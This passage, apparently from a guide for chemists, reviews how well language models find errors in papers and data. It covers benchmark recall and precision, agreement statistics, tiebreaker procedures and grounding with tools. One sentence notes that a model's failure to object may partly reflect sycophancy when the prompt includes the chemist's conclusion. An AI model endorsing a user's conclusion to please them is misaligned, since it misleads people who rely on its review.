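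### Newer scores

SPOT's scores are from spring 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Jayaram and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. The model found 55% of them in a single call. Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) found 90% with the same model by dividing each paper into segments, using more computation on the difficult ones and merging the results. Some of the gain over SPOT's scores comes from the grading, because Jayaram and colleagues accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while SPOT was stricter.

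Most other tests plant errors in sound papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues had language models rewrite passages of machine-learning papers so that a central claim no longer held. The tested models then listed the passages they judged most likely to contain the error. GPT-5's top ten included the right passage 39% of the time, and its top three included it 19% of the time.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors by hand in copies of five AI papers. Their checker used GPT-5 twice, once to find errors and once to discard false positives. It found 67% of the planted errors in mathematics and 54% of those in cross-references.

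The highest scores come from an October 2026 study of clinical trials led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the study extended a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers found 27% of the flaws planted in three manuscripts. The 15 models found 53% to 96%. Because the old manuscripts might have been in the models' training data, the researchers added trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) gives a top score of 99%, which Geekweek reports was for the newer papers. Two separate Claude models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key.

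| Test | Known errors | Best system | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT (Son and colleagues) | 91 acknowledged by authors | o3 | 21% | 6% |
| FLAWS (Xi and colleagues) | 713 planted by models | GPT-5 | 39% in ten guesses | – |
| AI papers (Bianchi and colleagues) | 90 planted by researchers | GPT-5, two passes | 60% | 83%, on other papers |
| Part of SPOT (Jayaram and colleagues) | 29 in equations and proofs | PAT | 90% | – |
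| Clinical trials (Geekweek) | 14 types, planted | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | – |

These figures do not form a single trend, because the errors differ so much. Reviewers can use a checklist to find standard flaws in clinical trials, such as faulty randomisation, but that may not work for a wrong assignment in an unfamiliar molecule. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also warns that errors written by language models may be the easiest for language models to notice, so the measured recall could be too high. *SciReview* avoids this by having experts plant the errors.

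A test with planted errors measures recall directly, but when a model flags a passage with no planted error, only an expert can tell whether it has found an error that was already there or invented one.

### How often the flags are right

Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. They then manually reviewed all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%.

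This precision is far above SPOT's 6%, partly because Bianchi and colleagues counted any objective mistake, including a wrong sign or a reference to the wrong equation. Such mistakes are common (the checker flagged nearly five per paper), and by the formula above, precision is higher when errors are more common. The researchers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious. The sample was also limited to 60 papers in which the checker had already reported a serious mistake.

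Other audits show that the results depend heavily on who checks the flagged errors. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen papers close to his own research. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five, including one in a proof he had co-written.

A much larger audit used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 659 astrophysics papers in detail and announced 872 major errors. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked the astrophysicist Paul Torrey to look at a few of them. The first on the list concerned a claim that simulations of galaxies match observations. Torrey thought the claim was generous but supported by evidence, although he had co-written a paper that criticised it. The model's proposed correction relied on a calibration that specialists generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of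 the 872 errors are the AI's own, and that the audit took up experts' time. A few hand-picked cases cannot show what fraction of the whole list is correct, but experts should have checked a random sample before the list was published as a count of errors.

Even simple automated checks need to be tested. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier report by the same researchers that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers led nowhere. They re-examined their program after a reader's question, and they warn that such an audit can report a large effect that comes from the program itself.

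Human reviewers also raise false objections. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by well-paid experts. The model's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

Reviews that raise many false objections can still be useful to people who know the work well. An author can often dismiss in seconds a false objection that might take an outside reader an hour to check. Google offered PAT, using an older Gemini model, to authors before two computer science conferences. Only 56% of respondents at one conference and 65% at the other found its feedback mostly or entirely factual, yet over 90% at both found it helpful.

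### Cases from chemistry and materials science

Few of the published cases come from chemistry. Son and colleagues had experts check the possible errors that models flagged in two materials papers in SPOT. One paper was about making covalent organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from organic molecules, and its authors had mislabelled several samples. o3 raised seven objections to this paper and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised five. The experts confirmed only one of the twelve, Gemini's objection that a surface area was given in cm² per gram instead of m² per gram, a 10,000-fold error.

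Several of the false flags would sound reasonable to a busy chemist. For example, o3 flagged a mismatch between the paper's recommended acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 M and the 0.2 M used throughout. But the recommended range was for the final mixture, and 0.2 M was the concentration of the acid before mixing.

The other paper was about treating thin films with argon beams. It calculated how strongly a liquid sticks to the film from the liquid's surface tension γ and the angle θ at which a drop meets the surface:

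work of adhesion = γ(1 + cos θ).

o3 flagged a value of 74.2 mJ/m² in the paper's table because it had calculated 106 mJ/m² from an angle of 62.1° for water. The experts found that o3 had used the data for another liquid, diiodomethane. The table is consistent with their finding, since diiodomethane has a surface tension of about 50.8 mJ/m², and 50.8 × (1 + cos 62.1°) is 74.6, close to the table's value. A flag can therefore be wrong even when it includes a calculation.

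There are lists of typical mistakes for NMR, but no comparable scores. *MolQuest* (2026), a benchmark for working out molecular structures, used language models to extract published spectra and check them for consistency, for instance by comparing the peak areas with the number of hydrogens in the formula. The models often misinterpreted missing OH and COOH hydrogens. These can exchange with deuterium in the solvent and disappear from the spectrum, so a correct spectrum of propanoic acid, C3H6O2, may show five hydrogens instead of six. The models also flagged valid peaks because of small differences in chemical shift. For example, such a model might object to the singlet of ethyl acetate at 2.07 ppm because one teaching page puts it at 1.97 ppm.

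*MolErr2Fix* (2025) tests the same skill on text. Models must detect and locate seven types of error in descriptions of molecules. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Polat, Kurban and colleagues used databases to help correct models' chemical claims and found that errors were harder to detect than to repair.

### Errors that never reach the write-up

All these tests use errors that a reader could in principle find in the document. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives typical examples, such as a speed-up that is 2.5-fold in the abstract but 2.25-fold in the results, or a "significant" difference with a *p*-value of 0.08. Auslander advises checking figures against tables late in a project to catch contradictions of this kind. A reader who knows the usual range can also spot a wrong unit.

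A model that sees only the write-up, however, cannot detect a contaminated sample or a badly corrected baseline if the write-up would be the same without the fault. Suppose a sloping baseline inflates the area of a singlet, and the chemist rounds the result and writes "3H". The chemist would have written "3H" with a flat baseline too. The model has the same input in both cases, so it is equally likely to flag the singlet. In the formula above, *r* then equals *f*, and precision falls to *b*. Neither a flag on the singlet nor the absence of one would be evidence about the baseline.

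Son and colleagues deliberately excluded such errors from SPOT by removing every report that could be confirmed only with outside data, code or other papers. Even perfect recall on SPOT would therefore not show that a model can find them.

Opening the files behind a paper can reveal errors that can't be found in its text. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) describes a company that used AI agents to rerun the work behind conference papers. One machine-learning paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but in the released model, 6.31% had been trained.

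Missing files can also cause false flags. When o3 reviewed the paper on organic frameworks, it flagged a claim of exceptional photocatalysis as lacking a comparison with earlier materials. The comparison was in the supplementary information, which o3 had not received.

Which errors a model can find depends on how much the chemist includes in the write-up. If the chemist reports only that the spectrum of the C4H8O2 sample is consistent with methyl propanoate, no reader can tell that the sample is ethyl acetate. Adding the peak list makes the error visible, because the quartet is at 4.14 ppm. Adding the unrounded peak areas and the spectrum would expose some baseline problems. Detecting an impurity that gives no signal in the spectrum would still require another measurement.

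### When the review finds nothing

A false flag wastes time, but a review without flags can do more harm if the chemist reads it as proof that the analysis is sound. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data that people had extracted from documents, then asked a model to review it. The model caught two of the 61 wrong entries. It approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and all 40 cells in which entries had been swapped, and it gave page numbers for the swapped entries.

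Son and colleagues saw something similar with a mathematics paper whose authors had withdrawn it over a hidden assumption. At first, o3 flagged symbols that the PDF conversion had garbled. After the researchers fixed the conversion, o3 reported no errors.

The value of a clean review depends on the reviewer's recall. Suppose 20 of 100 analyses contain an error and the reviewer never raises a false flag. At 60% recall, it catches 12 of the 20 and passes the other 8 along with the 80 sound analyses, so 9% of the analyses it passes are wrong. At o3's recall on SPOT, 16% would be wrong. If the errors don't show in the write-up, the reviewer catches none of them, and 20% would be wrong.

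The prompt also affects how well a model finds errors. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 found more flaws when asked specifically to look for errors than when asked for a general review. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) found that systems built to write whole reviews overlooked faulty logic. If the prompt includes the chemist's conclusion, a lack of objections may be partly due to sycophancy.

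A chemist can roughly estimate a model's recall by planting errors. For example, one could change the quartet from 4.14 to 2.14 ppm in a copy of the write-up, keep the assignment to a CH2 next to oxygen, and see whether the model flags the mismatch. Including a few sound write-ups would show how often it flags errors that aren't there. Furtmann and Gerard designed a similar test for clinical research in *Beyond Sycophancy*, using ten flawed and ten sound descriptions of methods. A handful of planted errors gives only a crude estimate, but if the model misses an obvious one, a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that an analysis is correct.

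## What agreement and disagreement between scientist and model are worth

An answer is more likely to be right if the scientist and the model both reach it after reading the data, but how much more likely depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. If their answers differ, at least one is wrong, and people who resolve the disagreement alone mostly keep their own answer, whether or not it is right.

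The arithmetic below assumes a blind review unless it says otherwise.

### How much agreement proves

The scientist's accuracy is *p*ₕ (h for human) and the model's is *p*ₘ. Suppose both are 80% and there are only two possible answers, as with the two esters. Suppose their errors are also independent, so the scientist is no more likely to be wrong where the model is wrong than where it is right. Then both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Two wrong answers always match with only two options, so the scientist and model agree in 68% of cases. When they agree, they are right 64/68 = 94% of the time.

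That is much better than 80%, but it requires the scientist's and the model's errors to be independent. Suppose both are wrong in 10% of cases, each alone is wrong in another 10%, and both are right in the other 70%. When they agree, they are then right 70/80 = 87.5% of the time.

| Both wrong | Both right | They disagree | Agreement is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| 4% (independent errors) | 64% | 32% | 94% |
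| 10% | 70% | 20% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 80% |

The scientist and the model are each 80% accurate in every row. In the last row they fail on exactly the same cases, so consulting the model adds nothing. Agreement becomes more common down the table but is weaker evidence that the shared answer is correct, so a chemist should not be reassured merely because the model nearly always agrees.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two readers with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂:

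both wrong = *e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)) √(*e*₂(1 − *e*₂)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. For two error rates of 20% this is 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*, so being wrong together in 10% of cases corresponds to a correlation of 0.375. The correlation averaged about 0.25 between the text answers of the pairs of language models they tested. They did not test pairs of a person and a model.

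The formula also shows that accuracy alone cannot determine how much agreement is worth. If one reader is wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 5%, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases when their errors are independent, but this could rise to 5% if the more accurate reader errs only on cases the other also gets wrong.

To count how often a clinician and a model are wrong together, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals record the clinician's diagnosis before showing the model's, run the model on the same information, and compare both with a reference answer. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, or both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases,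 but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many.

A chemist could do the same with samples of known structure, but would need a great many. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model unless the audit shows that joint errors are at most 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. Few research groups have that many reference samples, so it is safer for them to assume that some errors are shared.

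### Where shared errors come from

Two readers can share errors even if they learned from different sources, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 software experiment in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

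Suppose half of a chemist's spectra are easy and half are hard, and the chemist and the model each get 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Both still average 80%, and their errors are independent within each half. When they agree, they are right 99.7% of the time on the easy spectra but only 78% of the time on the hard ones. The overall figure of 91% is too low for the easy spectra and far too high for the hard ones, where the chemist most wants a second opinion.

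Chemists and language models have also learned much of their chemistry from the same textbooks and papers. If a published paper assigned the wrong structure to a compound, a chemist who compares a spectrum with that paper may repeat its error, and so may a model that trained on it. Their agreement is then evidence from only one source. A rule of thumb that is usually sound can also mislead both when it does not fit the molecule, as the rule about carbonyls and dipole moments misled all four models on MolP2SBench.

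In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) measured how far students and models share misconceptions. They used 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 50 students, in subjects including physics and biology but not chemistry. Each question had three wrong options, so random choice among them would match the students' most common wrong answer 33% of the time. When the models answered wrongly, they picked that answer between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the model. These were small and medium-sized open models from 2024, and trained chemists presumably hold fewer misconceptions than students. But the pattern appeared in models of very different sizes, which suggests that it does not come only from small models' weaknesses.

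A third cause is copying, the main risk in informed review. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from the physician trial by Everett and colleagues. When the model answered after the physician, it reproduced every diagnosis on the physician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

Suppose a scientist and a model would each be right 80% of the time on their own, but the model repeats the scientist's answer in half of all cases. Both are then right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 12%. When they agree, they are right 86% of the time, compared with 94% if the model never copied, even though the model's own accuracy is the same.

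### Why more possible answers make agreement stronger

When a question has many possible answers, two readers can both be wrong and still disagree. If *q* is the chance that two wrong answers are the same, and errors are otherwise independent, then

chance that agreement is right = *p*ₕ*p*ₘ / (*p*ₕ*p*ₘ + (1 − *p*ₕ)(1 − *p*ₘ)*q*).

In a two-way choice, *q* is 1, which gives the 94% above. With ten wrong answers that are equally likely to be chosen, *q* is 0.1, and an answer the scientist and model agree on is right 99.4% of the time.

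Medical diagnosis comes closer to this than a multiple-choice test does. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians and models answered in their own words, and the researchers matched the answers using a terminology that lists more than 83,000 disorders. Respondents tended to agree on right diagnoses and to differ in their wrong ones. A physician and a model were also less likely than two models to put the same wrong diagnosis first.

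Their results also show that the cases a model missed tended to be harder for physicians too. Physicians listed a correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. A physician could therefore often supply a correct diagnosis when the model had not, though less often than physicians' overall accuracy would suggest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may miss different cases.

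Wrong answers are rarely spread evenly across the options, because some are more tempting than others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a set where most questions had ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

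The value of agreement between a chemist and a model therefore depends on how many structures remain plausible after the obvious constraints. Many molecules have the formula C4H8O2, including butanoic acid. But once the chemist and the model have both used the quartet, triplet and singlet to narrow the list, they are choosing between two esters, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than it would be in any two-way choice.

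The value of *q* matters even more when the model is weak. Suppose a chemist identifies 60% of a set of drug-like molecules correctly and the model 21%, the Kimi system's success rate on such molecules. If two wrong answers match 5% of the time, agreement is right 89% of the time. If they match half the time, agreement is right only 44% of the time, below the chemist's own 60%. The model would then give the chemist's wrong answer more often than the right one, so its agreement should make the chemist more doubtful.

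### Two ways to settle a disagreement

When two readers disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one is right. If both are equally accurate, the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If the chemist is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, and their errors are independent, the chemist is right in 69% of their disagreements.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare two ways to resolve such cases. In the usual one, the person sees the AI's answer and decides whether to change their own. Two rates describe how well people do this. The hit rate, HR, is how often they adopt right advice that contradicts their answer, and the false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they adopt wrong advice that contradicts it. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep an answer when the AI agrees with it. An advised person can then end up with the right answer in three ways:

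- The person and the model are both right, with probability *p*ₕ*p*ₘ.
- The person is right, the model is wrong, and the person rejects its advice, with probability *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₘ)(1 − FAR).
- The person is wrong, the model is right, and the person adopts its advice, with probability (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ × HR.

Adding these gives

accuracy with advice = *p*ₕ*p*ₘ + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₘ)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ × HR.

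The alternative keeps the readings apart. The person and the model answer independently, and if they disagree, a second person reads the case without seeing the AI's answer and decides. Berger and colleagues call this a hybrid confirmation tree. If the second person is as accurate as the first and errors are independent, the second person's accuracy *p*ₕ takes the place of both 1 − FAR and HR:

accuracy with a tiebreaker = *p*ₕ*p*ₘ + *p*ₕ²(1 − *p*ₘ) + (1 − *p*ₕ)*p*ₘ*p*ₕ.

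Let the people and the model all be 80% accurate, and take HR = 0.34 and FAR = 0.20, the averages that Berger and colleagues found. Then

accuracy with advice = 0.640 + 0.128 + 0.054 = 0.82, and

accuracy with a tiebreaker = 0.640 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.90.

The whole difference comes from the last term, which covers cases where the first person is wrong and the model is right. In those cases, people who see the model's advice accept its correction only about a third of the time, while a fresh reader reaches the same answer as the model 80% of the time.

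With these accuracies, the first formula reduces to 0.80 + 0.16 × (HR − FAR). Someone who always followed the model or never did would stay at 0.80, so being generally more trusting or more sceptical would not help. Accuracy rises above 0.80 only when people adopt right advice more often than wrong advice. To match the tiebreaker, they would need to raise HR − FAR from 0.14 to 0.60, for example by adopting 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice.

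Neither procedure rechecks cases where the first person and the model agree, so shared errors limit the accuracy of both. Even with every disagreement settled correctly, accuracy would be 96% if the errors were independent, and 90% if both readers were wrong together in 10% of cases. In the second situation, half of the scientist's errors would never produce a disagreement. A chemist can sometimes settle a disagreement with a further measurement instead of a second opinion, but the shared errors remain unless the chemist also checks some agreements.

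### Ten sets of human judgements

Berger and colleagues tested the two procedures on ten existing datasets containing 41,809 two-way choices by 1,229 people. Two datasets concerned skin cancer, two concerned growths found in colonoscopies, and the others concerned the sentiment of beer and book reviews, fake hotel reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and criminal rearrest. The researchers paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out the decisions the tiebreaker scheme would have produced, and compared these with the decisions of people who had received AI advice.

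The scheme was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and in four datasets the uncertainty interval included zero. The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases, which is how often the scheme would need a second person.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Advised person ended up right | Tiebreaker ended up right |
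|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

The table shows that when the AI was wrong, the scheme was 11.9 points less accurate than advised people, including cases in which the first person agreed with the AI. The scheme was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the scheme was 10.4 points more accurate. If these differences held, the scheme would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

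The tiebreakers' 47% also suggests that the 0.90 in the worked example is too high. If errors were independent, tiebreakers would be equally accurate whether the AI was right or wrong. They did much worse when it was wrong, probably because many of those cases were hard for people too. Replacing the example's 80% with 71% and 47% lowers the scheme's accuracy to 0.83, barely above the 0.82 for advised people. The scheme did better in the actual data because the AI was right in most disagreements, whereas in the example the person and the AI are right equally often.

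Choosing a good tiebreaker made a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people of average accuracy did 9.7 points better with a high-performing tiebreaker than with AI advice, and 3.3 points worse with a low-performing one. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest having senior experts review only the disagreements. In a laboratory, a student and a model might read every spectrum, while an experienced spectroscopist might read only those on which they disagree.

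In four of the datasets, some people also received explanations with the AI's advice, such as highlighted words or heatmaps. The tiebreaker scheme was more accurate in 11 of the 16 versions, about equal in two and less accurate in three. None of these explanations was an argument like those a language model writes, and people may find such arguments more persuasive.

No dataset concerns laboratory data, and most of the AI systems were image classifiers or statistical models. Only the headlines dataset used a chatbot for advice, ChatGPT 3.5, which was right 52% of the time by the researchers' scoring. The sentiment datasets used RoBERTa, an older language model adapted to sort text into categories. Nobody worked under the scheme, so the tiebreakers did not know they were settling a dispute. A chemist who knows that a colleague and a model disagree may examine the data more closely or propose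 a third structure, which was impossible in these tasks.

The results still support having a chemist who disagrees with the model give the peak list, without either interpretation, to a colleague. A chemist who has already written down "methyl propanoate" is likely to keep that answer too often after reading the model's objection, while the colleague has no earlier answer to defend. Amoei and colleagues similarly advise hospitals to send disagreements to an independent second clinician.

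### A second model as tiebreaker

A second language model is cheaper and quicker to consult than a colleague, but it is more likely to share the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Using the best available model as a tiebreaker may therefore make the second opinion less independent.

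Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families helps catch false statements. They collected true-or-false judgments from 15 open models, reading them either from the models' text answers or from their internal activity. With one method of reading internal activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another method, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. When the models answered in text, up to 37% of the statements that both accepted were false.

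Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Legal questions differ from spectra, but a chemist who asks several chatbots about the same peak list should treat their agreement as much weaker evidence than several independent opinions.

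### When the model is much more accurate than the scientist

The tiebreaker scheme works poorly if the people involved are weak at the task. Suppose each person is right 55% of the time and the model 90%. Then

accuracy with a tiebreaker = 0.495 + 0.030 + 0.223 = 0.75,

whereas the model alone scores 0.90. Advised people would do worse still, at 0.68, if they adopted advice at the average rates above.

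This is because the scheme overrules the model only when both people reject its answer. Two people who are each right 55% of the time correctly overrule this model in 3% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 18%, a net loss of 15 points. If the two people and the model are each right 80% of the time, the people correctly overrule it in 12.8% of cases and wrongly in 3.2%, a net gain of almost 10 points.

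More generally, if errors are independent, the scheme beats the model alone only if two people who agree are right more often than the model. Two people who are each 80% accurate are right 94% of the time when they agree, so the scheme could improve on any model less accurate than that. For two people who are each 55% accurate, the limit is 60%.

The hotel reviews come close to the weak-human case, because people could tell fake reviews from real ones only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The tiebreaker scheme still beat ordinary AI advice by 6.6 points, its largest gain in any dataset, because people ignored so much of the good advice. But when participants also learned how accurate the AI was, those who received advice scored 6 points higher than the scheme did. A chemist with little experience of a technique would similarly benefit from knowing how often the model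 is right on comparable samples.

The independence assumption is optimistic for people as well as models. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the scheme on six datasets. In all six, it beat a majority vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but was less accurate than the machine alone. In five, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the machine's. Two chemists from the same group may likewise share a habit of interpretation that leads them to overrule a correct model, so a tiebreaker with a different background is preferable.

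### Letting the model's confidence decide

The calculations so far treat every case alike, but a model may be much more reliable on some cases than on others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used this variation to decide which cases need a person at all. They asked people recruited online to judge whether factual statements were true, and let them search the web. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

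The researchers first measured how often people were right after seeing each probability the AI gave. They call this curve a "sufficient statistic" because, under their assumptions, it is all they need to know about human behaviour to choose the best division of work. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the AI. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it.

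The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the confident cases and give people the rest. A second experiment tested this policy and several alternatives.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide every case without AI help | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without help | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

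Seeing the AI's probability made almost no difference for the cases left to people. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of people's failure to use the AI's information to overconfidence in their own. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false. Earlier work with radiologists had instead pointed to distrust of the AI. Agarwal and colleagues' participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided.

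The study gives a reason to question whether a scientist should interpret every case first. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the human and AI judgements would have been right 75.3% of the time, hardly better than the 74.9% from dividing the cases. However, the people making those judgements had already seen the AI's probability, so the calculation does not show how much an independent first reading would add.

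This changes the advice mainly for laboratories that process many similar samples and can check many of them against known structures. They could calibrate the model's confidence, accept high-confidence readings after a routine check, and have their chemists spend their time on the rest. They would need to recalibrate when the model or the type of sample changed.

A chemist with one unknown compound cannot do this. Agarwal and colleagues obtained calibrated probabilities by comparing GPT-4o's internal word probabilities with the correct answers for thousands of statements. When a model writes "I am 95% sure" in a chat window, that figure has not been calibrated in this way. Without such a record, the chemist has little basis for deferring to a confident model. The finding about overconfidence still applies, and the 95% in the chemist's own note may need as much scrutiny as the model's.

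## Tying the model's claims to calculation, records and experiment

A second chemist can settle a disagreement between a chemist and a model, but all three judgments may share a mistake. Grounding adds evidence that does not depend on those judgments, so it can expose an error even when they agree. For example, a calculation can contradict a structure supported by both the chemist's interpretation and the model's output.

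A check can settle a question only if the competing answers predict different results. Ethyl acetate and methyl propanoate have the same number of hydrogens, so counting them cannot tell the two apart, but the quartet appears at a different position in each compound's proton NMR spectrum. It helps to write down what each candidate predicts before running the check.

### Calculated properties and tool calls

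Some properties can be calculated from a molecule's structure with simple arithmetic. One is the topological polar surface area, which drug researchers use to estimate whether a molecule can cross a membrane. It is the sum of fixed contributions, taken from a published table, for each group containing nitrogen or oxygen. In ethyl acetate, the carbonyl oxygen contributes 17.07 square ångströms and the other oxygen 9.23, for a total of 26.30.

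Reed (2025), in *Augmented and Programmatically Optimized LLM Prompts Reduce Chemical Hallucinations*, asked GPT-4o-mini for this property of 140 molecules. With a plain request, the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was 62.34. The median error was 49.43, larger than the median value of the property itself in Reed's collection of molecules (44.3).

Reed then gave the model two kinds of help. Ordinary chemistry software listed the functional groups in each molecule, counted its nitrogen and oxygen atoms, and supplied the relevant entries from the table. A prompt optimiser tried combinations of instructions and worked examples and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. The model returned a list of contributions, and ordinary code added them up because models can make mistakes in addition. The root-mean-square error fell to 11.76 for the same model and molecules.

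Removing one part at a time shows where the improvement came from.

| Prompt | Root-mean-square error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 62.34 | 49.43 |
| Full prompt | 11.76 | 0.02 |
| Without the list of functional groups | 13.21 | 0 |
| Without the table of contributions | 16.01 | 5.0 |
| Without the optimiser's description of the data | 23.84 | 14.25 |
| Without the worked examples | 42.72 | 35.30 |

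The worked examples mattered more than the chemical data. Without them, the model got most answers badly wrong even when given the correct groups and table, so supplying correct information does not ensure that a model will use it. Some large errors remained even with the full prompt, mostly on molecules with more nitrogen atoms. Reed warns that the approach may fail on complex or unfamiliar molecules.

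The "true" values in this experiment also came from a calculation. The software that listed the functional groups can compute the polar surface area directly, so a chemist who needs the number should run that software instead of asking the model.

Many current systems let the model do this itself. In a *tool call*, the model names a program and its inputs, and other software runs the program and returns the result. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 tools, and graded the results with fixed programs instead of another language model. Every model did better with tools. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with them and 0.239 without. The test did not include the flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

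Nearly half the credit still went unearned. When identifying a molecule from its spectra, the best model ranked the correct structure first 59% of the time. The most common error in the analytical tasks was finding the right formula but choosing the wrong isomer, as a chemist would by confusing the two esters.

Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026) point out in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that results like these come from the whole system, not the language model alone. A chemist who reads that a model with tools can solve a certain kind of spectrum should not expect the same model to solve it in a plain chat window.

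The tools also make errors, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that these errors limit what chemistry agents can do. For example, Shoolery's rule was off by 0.31 ppm for the quartet of ethyl acetate. A rule with that much error could not separate the carbamate and urea in MolP2SBench, which differed by 0.18 ppm.

### Looking things up in records

In retrieval, software searches a database or documents and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model does not have to rely on recall. In *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025), retrieval improved results by an average of 17.4% over answers given without it. This is a relative gain, so a model that had answered 50% of questions correctly would reach about 59%.

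A model with access to the right database can still return the wrong data, and the wording of the request can make this more likely. *Evaluation of search-enabled pretrained Large Language Models on retrieval tasks* (2025) tested GPT-4o on requests for data from PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds. Requests to "show" or "list" data tended to work better than requests to "analyze" or "retrieve" it, which often led the model to produce different information or code that did not work.

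The model can also misreport a genuine record, as Copilot did when it took a supplier's figure for the dye 1,8-ANS and ignored the unit. The chemist therefore needs to open the linked record and confirm that the compound, unit and conditions match. For the C4H8O2 sample, the chemist would look up the quartet of ethyl acetate in a table of reference shifts, preferably measured in the same solvent.

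### Code that runs

A model can also write a program to analyse the data. The advantage over an answer in prose is that anyone can read the program and run it again. Running it also exposes some errors. For example, if the program refers to a column that does not exist, it stops with an error message.

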